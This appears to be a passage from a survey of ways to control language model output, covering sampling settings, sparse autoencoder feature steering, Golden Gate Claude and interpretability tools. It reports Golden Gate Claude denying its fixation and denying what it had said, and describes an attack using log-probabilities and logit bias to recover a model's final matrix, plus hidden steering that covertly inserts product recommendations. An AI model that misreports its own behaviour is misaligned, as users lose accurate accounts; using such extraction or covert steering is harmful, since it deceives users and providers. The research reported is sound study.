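Later experiments that displayed uncertainty in other forms had better results. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) had people research products with a chatbot-style search tool. When the tool gave wrong information, people tended to rely on it and chose badly. Colouring parts of the answers by the model's confidence substantially increased how often people spotted the errors, and improved their decisions. The result may differ from the one for code because there are few ways to word a product's measurements, so a low probability on a number is more likely to mean doubt about the number.

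Expressing uncertainty in words can also help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

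The words only help if they track the model's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right when they read its ordinary explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. The system put the probability into words instead of showing it to users, which suggests that people can benefit from a model's internals without seeing them.

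### Providers withdraw the settings

Developers who build on the newest models can no longer adjust most of these settings.

| Model | Custom temperature and top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Either one, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cause an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers should omit them; some values cause an error |
| GPT-5.2 | Work only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
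| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | No support |
| Gemini 3 | Google strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Have no effect |

The GPT-5.2 entry comes from a table that a developer posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. That exception no longer applies to OpenAI's top model, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has no "none" setting for reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

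Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the most specific reason not to lower the temperature. It says that Google optimized the models' reasoning for the default of 1.0, and that lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. Looping is plausible at low temperatures because, once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, another repetition is often the most likely continuation, and a little randomness helps the model break out of the loop.

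Some users disagree. The developer who started the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip* complained that at a temperature of 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes to code. That is one person's experience, and it doesn't show that a lower temperature would have fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash and all later models, including Gemini 4. For more deterministic output, Google advises developers to write a system instruction with explicit rules. An instruction can make the most likely token even more likely, but the program still samples at random, so it can't guarantee the same text twice. Even a temperature of 0 didn't guarantee that, because small numerical differences between runs can change which token is most likely.

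The news site AI Beat (2026) reported that Anthropic considered these parameters a poor way to control output and prompting a more reliable one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* states that developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities, but gives no reason. The guide doesn't list logit bias among the parameters to remove, and OpenAI's reference page still describes it, with a warning that support differs between models.

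Access to log-probabilities had been disappearing for longer. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, records an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. One likely motive is secrecy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that log-probabilities and logit bias can be used together to work out facts about a model's internals. A model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix. If the activation holds 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 lists. Someone who collects enough outputs can count the independent lists and so learn the activation's length.

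"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that used logit bias and log-probabilities to recover the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Log-probabilities also make it easier to train a copy of a model, because they give more information than the chosen word alone.

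Instead of temperature, the providers offer a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic has five effort levels for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has three thinking levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These settings trade time and cost against quality, which users can understand. They probably work more like CTRL's control codes than like temperature. In gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, the effort level is a line of text in the system prompt.

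When a model stops supporting temperature, apps can be left with controls that do nothing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A person using an app built on OpenRouter could move the temperature slider, get a different answer because sampling is random anyway, and conclude that the slider caused the change.

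People who run open-weight models on their own computers keep all five settings and can read every probability, since they control the program that samples the tokens. But a display built this way describes the open model, so it can't show a GPT-6.2 user which parts of an answer GPT-6.2 was unsure about.

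## Golden Gate Claude and the cost of turning up a feature

Turning up an internal feature can make a model write more about a chosen subject, which temperature and the other sampling settings can't do. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up a single feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies.

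### Finding the feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had worked on small models, would also work on a commercial one. They trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

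The bridge feature comes from that largest SAE. The texts that activate it most strongly are nearly all about the bridge, while similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco landmarks activate it more weakly. The researchers trained the SAE only on text, but pictures of the bridge also activate the feature, as does the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. However, the label fits only strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

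### How clamping works

To learn whether the feature also affects what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a value they chose. They first split the activation x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, the error e:

x = x̂ + e

In the sum that makes up the reconstruction, they replaced one feature's value, f, with the chosen value, c, left the other terms alone, and added the error back. Everything except the clamped feature cancels out, so the new activation is

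x′ = x + (c − f) · d

where d is the feature's direction. The layers above then continue from x′. The researchers did this at every token, including those in the user's message.

Adding the error back matters because the SAE can miss up to 35% of the variation. If the model continued from the reconstruction alone, a change in its output could come from the missing variation instead of the clamp. With the error included, clamping a feature to the value it already has leaves the activation unchanged.

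The formula also shows how clamping differs from ordinary steering, which adds the same amount at every token. The table gives a feature's value at three tokens before and after each kind of change, scaled so that its highest value in the SAE's training data is 1.

| Original value | Add 5 | Clamp to 5 | Subtract 1 | Clamp to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 5 | −0.6 | 0 |
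| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Clamping a feature and adding to it have nearly the same effect when turning it up, since most features are at zero on most tokens. The two methods differ more when turning a feature off. Clamping it to 0 removes it where it is present and does not change other tokens, while subtracting from it pushes it below zero on tokens where it was absent, and the SAE's encoder never produces negative values.

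Templeton and colleagues use the same units, so a clamp of 10 means ten times the feature's highest recorded value. They usually had to clamp a feature above its natural maximum to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. They typically used values between −10 and 10. Around ±100, the model usually broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

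The researchers also compared clamping features with adding a mean-difference vector built from only one or two examples of each kind. In two of seven cases, the vector steered about as well as the feature. In the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature gave useful results. The comparison favored features because the researchers had picked cases in which feature steering already worked. They noted that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

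### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

Anthropic put the altered model online two days after the paper came out, announcing it in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). Visitors to claude.ai could talk to it by clicking a bridge logo. The demo changed a single feature by a fixed amount, which visitors, unlike the researchers, could not adjust.

When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". The recipe it gave him for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and letting the bridge dry so that pedestrians could walk along it.

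In a longer conversation, the user could do little about this by typing. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a transcript posted by the GitHub user riceissa (2024), the model introduced itself as "particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge". When asked why it was obsessed, it denied having a fixation, then denied having mentioned the bridge in its first response, which had opened with "Welcome to the Golden Gate Bridge". The user proposed a game in which the model must not mention the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies. The model agreed, but failed in every round. In one, it offered bright orange and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco.

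The model followed the conversation well enough to accept the rules and admit defeat, but it couldn't keep to them. Its answers also didn't help the user understand what was happening. A notice on the page gave the accurate explanation, that the model was an experiment, and warned people not to expect "reasonable" responses.

Anthropic described the technique as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and stressed that it involved no hidden prompt or fine-tuning. The intervention is precise in that it moves activations along one direction at one layer, but its effect on the replies was far from precise.

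### Evidence of a causal effect

Before the researchers clamped the feature, they knew only which inputs activated it. As with the tree units in image generators, it could have been active without affecting the output, and clamping rules that out. Clamping also tests the label in a new setting, because the researchers based the label on texts where the feature was active, then turned the feature up in conversations where it wasn't. An arbitrary change of the same size might have garbled the text, but there is no reason to expect that it would have made the model write about bridges.

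Other features in the paper give stronger evidence, because clamping them changed more than the topic. One is active on many kinds of programming errors. When the researchers clamped it to 3, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to −5 and gave the model code with a misspelled variable, it responded with the output the correct code would have produced. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to 5 and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

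Golden Gate Claude shows what a feature does at several times its natural maximum, which is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on that feature at ordinary values. It also doesn't show that anyone can use the feature for fine control. For example, a travel company might want its chatbot to mention the bridge slightly more often to people planning a trip to San Francisco, and otherwise to behave as before. The company would need to know how often the bridge came up at each setting, whether the itineraries stayed accurate, and whether answers about other cities, such as Lisbon, changed.

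By design, the demo did not address these questions. Anyone could see that steering had worked when a pretzel recipe mentioned the bridge, so no comparison to the ordinary model was needed. The replies were also meant to be absurd, so a useless recipe counted as part of the joke rather than as damage to the model's performance. Templeton and colleagues said their aim was to show that features have the expected causal effects, not to improve steering. In the blog post *EIS XIII* (2024), a critic praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but worried that the company's interpretability research might be better explained by "safety washing", or work done to look responsible, than by practical safety work.

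### Anthropic measures the side effects

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering quantitatively on the same model. It covers 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They used a benchmark called BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias, and other questions to ask for opinions on abortion and immigration. The post describes steering as adding a constant along the feature's direction and refers to the earlier paper for details.

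MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range. The researchers had not expected all 29 features to share this "sweet spot". Accuracy on PubMedQA followed much the same pattern. The researchers then looked for effects on bias within the range.

Some effects were large and in the expected direction. This table shows how the model's opinions shifted, in percentage points, as the strength went from −5 to 5:

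| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | not reported | +3.9 |

The abortion feature shifted the model's opinions on immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants did. A plausible reason is that certain views on abortion and immigration often appear together in political writing, much as older faces and glasses appeared together in the portraits behind the age slider. Someone who turned up this feature to change the model's opinions on abortion would also change its opinions on immigration.

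The bias tests gave similar surprises. Turning a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, though the label might suggest a fall, and raised the age bias score by 13%. The researchers chose features by what activates them, and concluded that this doesn't reliably predict the effects of steering. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) includes a small comparison in which prompts had side effects too, with instructions about abortion also shifting answers on immigration.

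The most encouraging result was that two features, one for neutrality and one for balanced perspectives, tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the balanced-perspectives feature lowered the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

The range from −5 to 5 is less safe than the exam scores suggest. Durmus and colleagues asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Unsteered, it offered six completions, using both "he" and "she" for the nurse. With gender bias awareness at 5, it gave one completion, using "she", and added a short lecture on women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. The change at 5 matters to someone who wanted a sentence finished, but a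 multiple-choice exam would probably miss it.

The researchers called their results mixed. They concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone planning to deploy a steered model should evaluate it carefully first. They tested only 29 of the model's millions of features and estimated each answer from ten samples. They also applied steering to the question as well as the reply, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

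If both publications measure strength in the same units, the clamp of 10 that made Claude identify itself as the bridge is well outside the range in which steering the 29 tested features did little damage. The bridge feature wasn't among them, so its range could be different.

### Why effect and damage rise together

A strong push is much larger than the rest of the activation, as in the toy example of steering strength. In most language models, each layer also rescales an activation to a standard length before using it, so the rest shrinks. If the activation started with no component along the steering direction, and r is the steering strength divided by the activation's original length, the steered direction takes up r²/(1 + r²) of the squared length, and the rest shrinks to 1/√(1 + r²) of its size without steering.

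| r | Share of squared length along the steering direction | Size of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 |

"Everything else" includes the user's question, the grammar of the sentence so far and the facts the answer needs. The effect also builds up, because the model predicts each new token from text that includes the earlier steered tokens.

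This suggests that the intended effect should grow with steering strength and then collapse, since a model producing gibberish can't express the concept either. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found this pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to narcissism to imitating Marie Curie. They used mean-difference vectors instead of SAE features, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. The targeted trait grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell sharply throughout the range.

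The peak came at different steering strengths for different behaviours. Personality traits and harmful tendencies such as deception peaked earlier than personas such as pirates, while a few formatting habits kept benefiting from stronger steering. Vectors built from more examples tolerated higher strengths. Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well a vector steered and the gap between the positive and negative examples used to build it (a correlation of −0.045). That measure therefore doesn't help in choosing a strength, and someone has to try several and read the results.

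Trying several strengths may not be enough, because the right strength also depends on the prompt. One attempt to recreate the bridge demo with the Eiffel Tower used a feature from layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

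The best setting across many prompts was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest natural value, and the usable range around it was narrow. Strengths above 20, a little over four times the natural maximum, almost always produced gibberish. Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated a factor of 10. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why, though its size may have helped.

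Even at the best setting, replies averaged 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Clamping produced mentions of the tower more reliably than adding did, without hurting fluency, although AxBench had found adding better in Gemma models. Lowering the temperature and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once worked barely better than steering one.

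A company might have a practical reason to turn up a feature, such as making its model refuse dangerous requests more often. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, tested candidates on 250 other prompts, and clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12. These are raw feature values, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's multiples.

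| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the feature's value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about five points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and halved the mathematics score. The researchers found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so its scores fell because it gave more wrong answers. On MMLU, it had started to favour answer C.

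The loss of accuracy doesn't seem specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also turned up a feature for Western philosophy, which could reduce accuracy even more. One answer from the steered model included the claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B gave the same trade-off, with the mathematics score falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

These losses look worse than Anthropic's, where the model mostly kept its capability at steering values between −5 and 5. The difference could come from the models, the layers, or the SAEs. Phi-3 Mini's SAE had only 24,576 features, so each may have covered a broader mixture of concepts. But a safe range is useful only if steering within it changes the text. Phi-3 Mini's text mostly began to change only at values above 10, and by 10 the model had already lost a good deal of accuracy.

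Steering the model only some of the time could reduce this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues suggested turning up the refusal feature only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, and Anthropic's researchers proposed changing one feature only when another is active. The model would then handle ordinary questions as usual, but it would still be weakened on prompts that triggered the steering.

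## Neuronpedia and Goodfire Ember: public tools for browsing and steering features

Anthropic fixed both the feature and its strength in Golden Gate Claude, but two other services let people choose them. Neuronpedia is a free website for inspecting and steering open-weight models. Ember was a service from the interpretability company Goodfire, which launched it in December 2024 and deprecated it in February 2026.

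Choosing a feature is the hard part, because there are so many. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. That makes about 426,000 features, too many for anyone to read through. Much of the work behind Neuronpedia and Ember went into helping people find the right one.

### A web page for every feature

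The forerunner of these tools was OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website that opened in April 2020 with a page for every significant neuron in eight image classifiers. InfoQ (2020) reported that it showed synthetic images for the neurons, the photographs that activated them most, and plots of their responses to families of artificial pictures. If a researcher suggested that one neuron in GoogLeNet detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, other people could open the three neurons' pages and check. Producing the pictures for a network could take hundreds of hours of computing, and OpenAI did it once for everyone. Users could look at the neurons but not change them.

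Neuronpedia has similar pages for features in language models. For example, Li and colleagues examined feature 983 at layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, whose label is "references to plants and plant-related topics". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the labels for this set of SAEs.

The page's main evidence is a list of texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted. To collect them, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in total, through the model and recorded the feature's value at every token. The page shows the strongest examples and some weaker ones, and a histogram shows how often the feature is active and how its values are spread. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear only about five times in these passages, so its label would be based on very few examples.

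The page also lists the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. For feature 983, the raised tokens include "plant", "plants" and "planted". The calculation is

s = W · d

where d is the feature's direction, W is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into logits, and s has one score for every token in the vocabulary. This treats the direction as if it went straight to the output. For a feature at layer 4, the activation still has to pass through more than 20 layers, any of which can change its effect, so the list is a rough guess.

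Finally, visitors can enter their own text and see where the feature is active, which is useful because labels can leave things out. Li and colleagues show a passage that strongly activated feature 983 in which "plant" means a factory. They conclude that the feature mainly responds to the word and links it to botany.

People can search more than 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia in two ways. One compares the search phrase with the features' labels, so a feature with a bad label is hard to find. The other runs a text through the model and lists the features the text activates most, so it doesn't depend on labels.

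### How a model labels a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method behind these labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts with one neuron's value at each token and asked it to explain what the neuron responds to. They scored each explanation with the prediction test that Cunningham and colleagues later applied to SAE features.

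In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported results for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations.

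The score also tends to be too high for labels that are too broad. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test texts contain 1,000 tokens and "stop" appears 10 times, 8 of them after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" predicts activity all 10 times and is wrong twice, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.89 with the real values. Test texts usually include many that activate the feature, so there are few places where a broad label can fail.

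EleutherAI tried tests that take less compute and ask for yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a model uses a label to judge which of several passages activate the feature. Of the passages, 50 do, drawn evenly from the whole range of the feature's values, and 20 random ones don't. A model that always answers yes would be right 71% of the time (50 out of 70), so the researchers average the accuracy on the two groups, which gives that model 50%. In *fuzzing*, all the passages activate the feature, but some have the wrong tokens highlighted, and the model has to judge which highlights are correct.

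These scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those of the older method. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. This made it affordable to label millions of features, but broad labels remained a problem because a random passage rarely contains "stop". When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences that fit each label, the sentences for a significant fraction of labels didn't activate the feature.

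Some features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them. One that EleutherAI examined was active on various function words and punctuation marks. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself", and the labelling model corrected its label once it was given that list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a score for such cases, which tests a label against the effects of changing the feature. Most labels describe only the texts that activate a feature, which Anthropic's tests of 29 features had shown to be an unreliable guide to steering.

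### Turning a feature up on Neuronpedia

Visitors to Neuronpedia can set a slider for each feature they choose and see the steered reply beside the ordinary one. Golden Gate Claude did not offer this comparison, which people need to notice subtle changes.

The site offers three ways to apply the slider. The table shows how each affects an activation's reading along a direction of length 1 when the strength is 2.

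| Method | Reading was 0 | Reading was 1.6 | Reading was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (the default): adds the strength | 2 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Orthogonal decomposition: multiplies the reading by the strength | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Projection cap: limits the reading to the strength | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

Only the additive method can introduce a concept into an unrelated conversation, as happened with Golden Gate Claude. The multiplying method strengthens or weakens concepts already present. The cap prevents extremes and leaves most text unchanged, which suits someone who wants to stop a model drifting into strange behaviour. Neuronpedia uses the cap with the Assistant Axis, a direction researchers found for keeping a chatbot in its usual persona.

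The site's example request sets a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, which together add 154 times the feature's direction to the model's activations. The effect of adding that much is hard to judge without testing it on that particular model.

### From a game to a research platform

In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Johnny Lin (2025) recalls starting Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a game and a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data and code from OpenAI. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and a language model scored them. The game had leaderboards, pixel art and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

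That shows volunteers could do the work well, but there were far too many features for them to explain. Ten thousand explanations would cover only part of one layer's SAE for Gemma 2 2B. But Lin says he closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. He then turned the site into a service for interpretability researchers, with an interface that let their programs fetch data and steer models. In March 2025 he released its code and more than 4 terabytes of data, covering 11 models.

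By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed about 40 models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and independent researchers have published sparse autoencoders or other tools there, and Anthropic is among the site's funders. Its newest sections include one for natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. All the models are open-weight, so people who use Claude or GPT-6.2 can't look up the features behind a reply they received.

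The biggest addition since the feature pages is a tool for drawing *circuit graphs*, which show how features work together to produce one next token. The software, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of part of a layer from its input as a sum of a few features. For a given prompt, the program holds constant the rescaling inside each layer and the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A feature's value, before its threshold applies, is then a weighted sum of the features and tokens that came before it, so the program can calculate how much each one contributed. It removes the minor contributors, and the user groups and names the rest.

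In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) demonstrates this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, combines Texas with "capital", and arrives at Austin. Users can test this by steering groups of features in the graph:

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
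| Turn down the "capital" features | Texas |
| Turn down the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" rather than proof, which seems fair. The answers changed in the way the graph predicted, and Albany is a capital, so the model had lost only the state. A user who asked the model to explain its answer would get an account of the steps but couldn't remove one to see what happened. However, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, because the attention pattern is fixed. Some contributions also come from computation that the transcoders miss. In August 2025, prompts were limited to 64 tokens, which ruled out most real conversations.

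### Ember: clicking on a word to find its features

In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced Ember's predecessor, a chat window connected to Llama 3 8B. Claude wrote the feature labels. Goodfire tested them with a harder version of the detection test, in which a model had to match a label to one of four texts. The three wrong texts came from features with similar labels, so a label that was too broad would often fail.

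Users didn't have to search by label. They could select a word in the model's reply and see which features had contributed to it. The program calculated how quickly this quantity rose with each feature's value, and added up the results over all the tokens so far:

L = (logit of the chosen token) − (average of all logits)

Goodfire subtracted the average because a feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Without the subtraction, such features would clutter the list.

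Mark Bissell, a Goodfire employee, demonstrated this in a talk, *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025). He gave the model his email address and told it never to reveal it. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. Bissell clicked on "confidential" in its earlier reply, found a feature for discussions of sensitive information, and raised it by about 60%. The model then refused to give the address. This is a good example of debugging because the failure led him to a likely cause he could test. However, he tested only one reply and didn't try rewording the instruction.

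The sliders in the 2024 preview ran from minus to plus the highest value that Goodfire had recorded for each feature. This was a cautious range, since Templeton and colleagues usually had to exceed a feature's maximum to get interesting results from Claude 3 Sonnet. Within it, some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspected that a concept may be spread over several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. One feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing it often took several, perhaps because later layers restored what was missing.

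Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with tools for programmers as well as a chat window. Its documentation listed three ways to find features. The simplest for a newcomer was Auto Steer, which took a typed request such as "be funny". *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports that Auto Steer then generated examples that did and didn't show the behaviour, looked for features that distinguished the two, and chose a value for each feature. It returned a short list of features with their values.

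Auto Steer solved the search problem by letting people describe what they wanted, as they already did with chatbots. It added a list of edits that users could inspect and adjust. The list is only worth having if the edits work about as well as putting "be funny" in the prompt.

In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire's Eric Ho (2024) argued that feature steering could work better than prompting because prompts force binary choices, while a feature can be set to any strength. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust a few settings for each group instead of writing ten prompts. Steering could also depend on the situation, for example by offering angry customers bigger discounts. He said that steering would add to prompting, not replace it.

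The claim that prompts are binary is too strong, because a user can ask for "about 80 words" or "a little more technical detail". Ho's evidence was a chart of how reply length changed as Goodfire turned up a conciseness feature, and it included no prompts for comparison. Bhalla and colleagues had recently compared prompting with other steering methods and found that prompting worked better.

Conditional steering makes a better case for these tools, since a program can react to features while the model is still writing. Goodfire turned up a refusal feature only when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It reported much greater resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of performance. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy for the damage they saw when refusal steering was always on. Bissell showed a commercial version,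 in which a feature for drinks became active partway through a reply and triggered a hidden instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, without the reader seeing anything unusual.

In a post on safety, Goodfire said it had removed from Ember features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that it filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access. Removing the features was a sensible precaution for a public service, but it hid the ones that someone checking a model for bad behaviour would most want to see. Filtering features also depends on labels or examples, so it can miss a feature whose harmful effect appears only when someone turns it up.

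### Why Ember closed and what Goodfire sells now

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older posts that it had deprecated the SAE demo and its programming interface. Goodfire gives no reason in the notice. Paint With Ember, the canvas for painting with image features, has closed too. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is still available on Neuronpedia.

The company was well funded. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported on 5 February that investors had valued it at $1.25 billion. Its interests had moved from adjusting finished models to influencing how developers train them. Two of its staff told the podcast Latent Space about a plan to read a model's internals, edit them, and eventually use interpretability during training. One likely reason for the closure is that a public tool for steering Llama no longer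 fitted this plan.

Goodfire now sells Silico. *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it to teams that train or fine-tune their own models. Silico looks for faults such as predictions that rest on accidental patterns in the training data. An AI agent does much of the work, planning and running the experiments. The consultancy Verdantix lists a macOS version for individual researchers as well as one for companies. Under Carter and Nielsen's distinction, Silico is closer to outsourcing than Ember was, because the agent does the exploring and gives the user the results.

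The best-documented commercial use of Ember was for reading features, not steering them. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, used it to detect personal information in chatbot conversations in several languages.

### Who can use these tools

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, presented at a design research conference in December 2025, studies feature steering by people with no technical background. The researchers found that existing interfaces overwhelmed these users with choices of what to type and which features to steer. They built a simpler interface on Ember, with fewer controls and a clear comparison between replies, and refined it through several rounds of user testing. Lay people found it most valuable for creating personas for particular purposes. Sliders suit this task because a personality has several qualities that vary by degree, though people already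 create personas with a sentence or two of prompting. Because the interface ran on Ember, Goodfire's decision removed the service it depended on.

Li and colleagues built ConceptViz for researchers who start with a concept and need to find a matching feature. It suggests clearer wording for a search, recommends which layer's SAE to look in, and arranges the features on a map by the meaning of their labels. It also plots how strongly each text activates a feature against how well the text fits the label, which revealed the factory example. A user can then steer the feature to test its effect. When a user turned up feature 983 and asked the model to continue a sentence about a beautiful garden, the continuation was full of plants. With the feature turned down, the model wrote about the surroundings and emotions instead.

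Twelve computer science students tried ConceptViz for 40 minutes after a short training session. They first looked for the feature that best matched "negative emotions", then explored a topic they chose. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use it again. One participant said that steering sometimes took several attempts to show anything meaningful.

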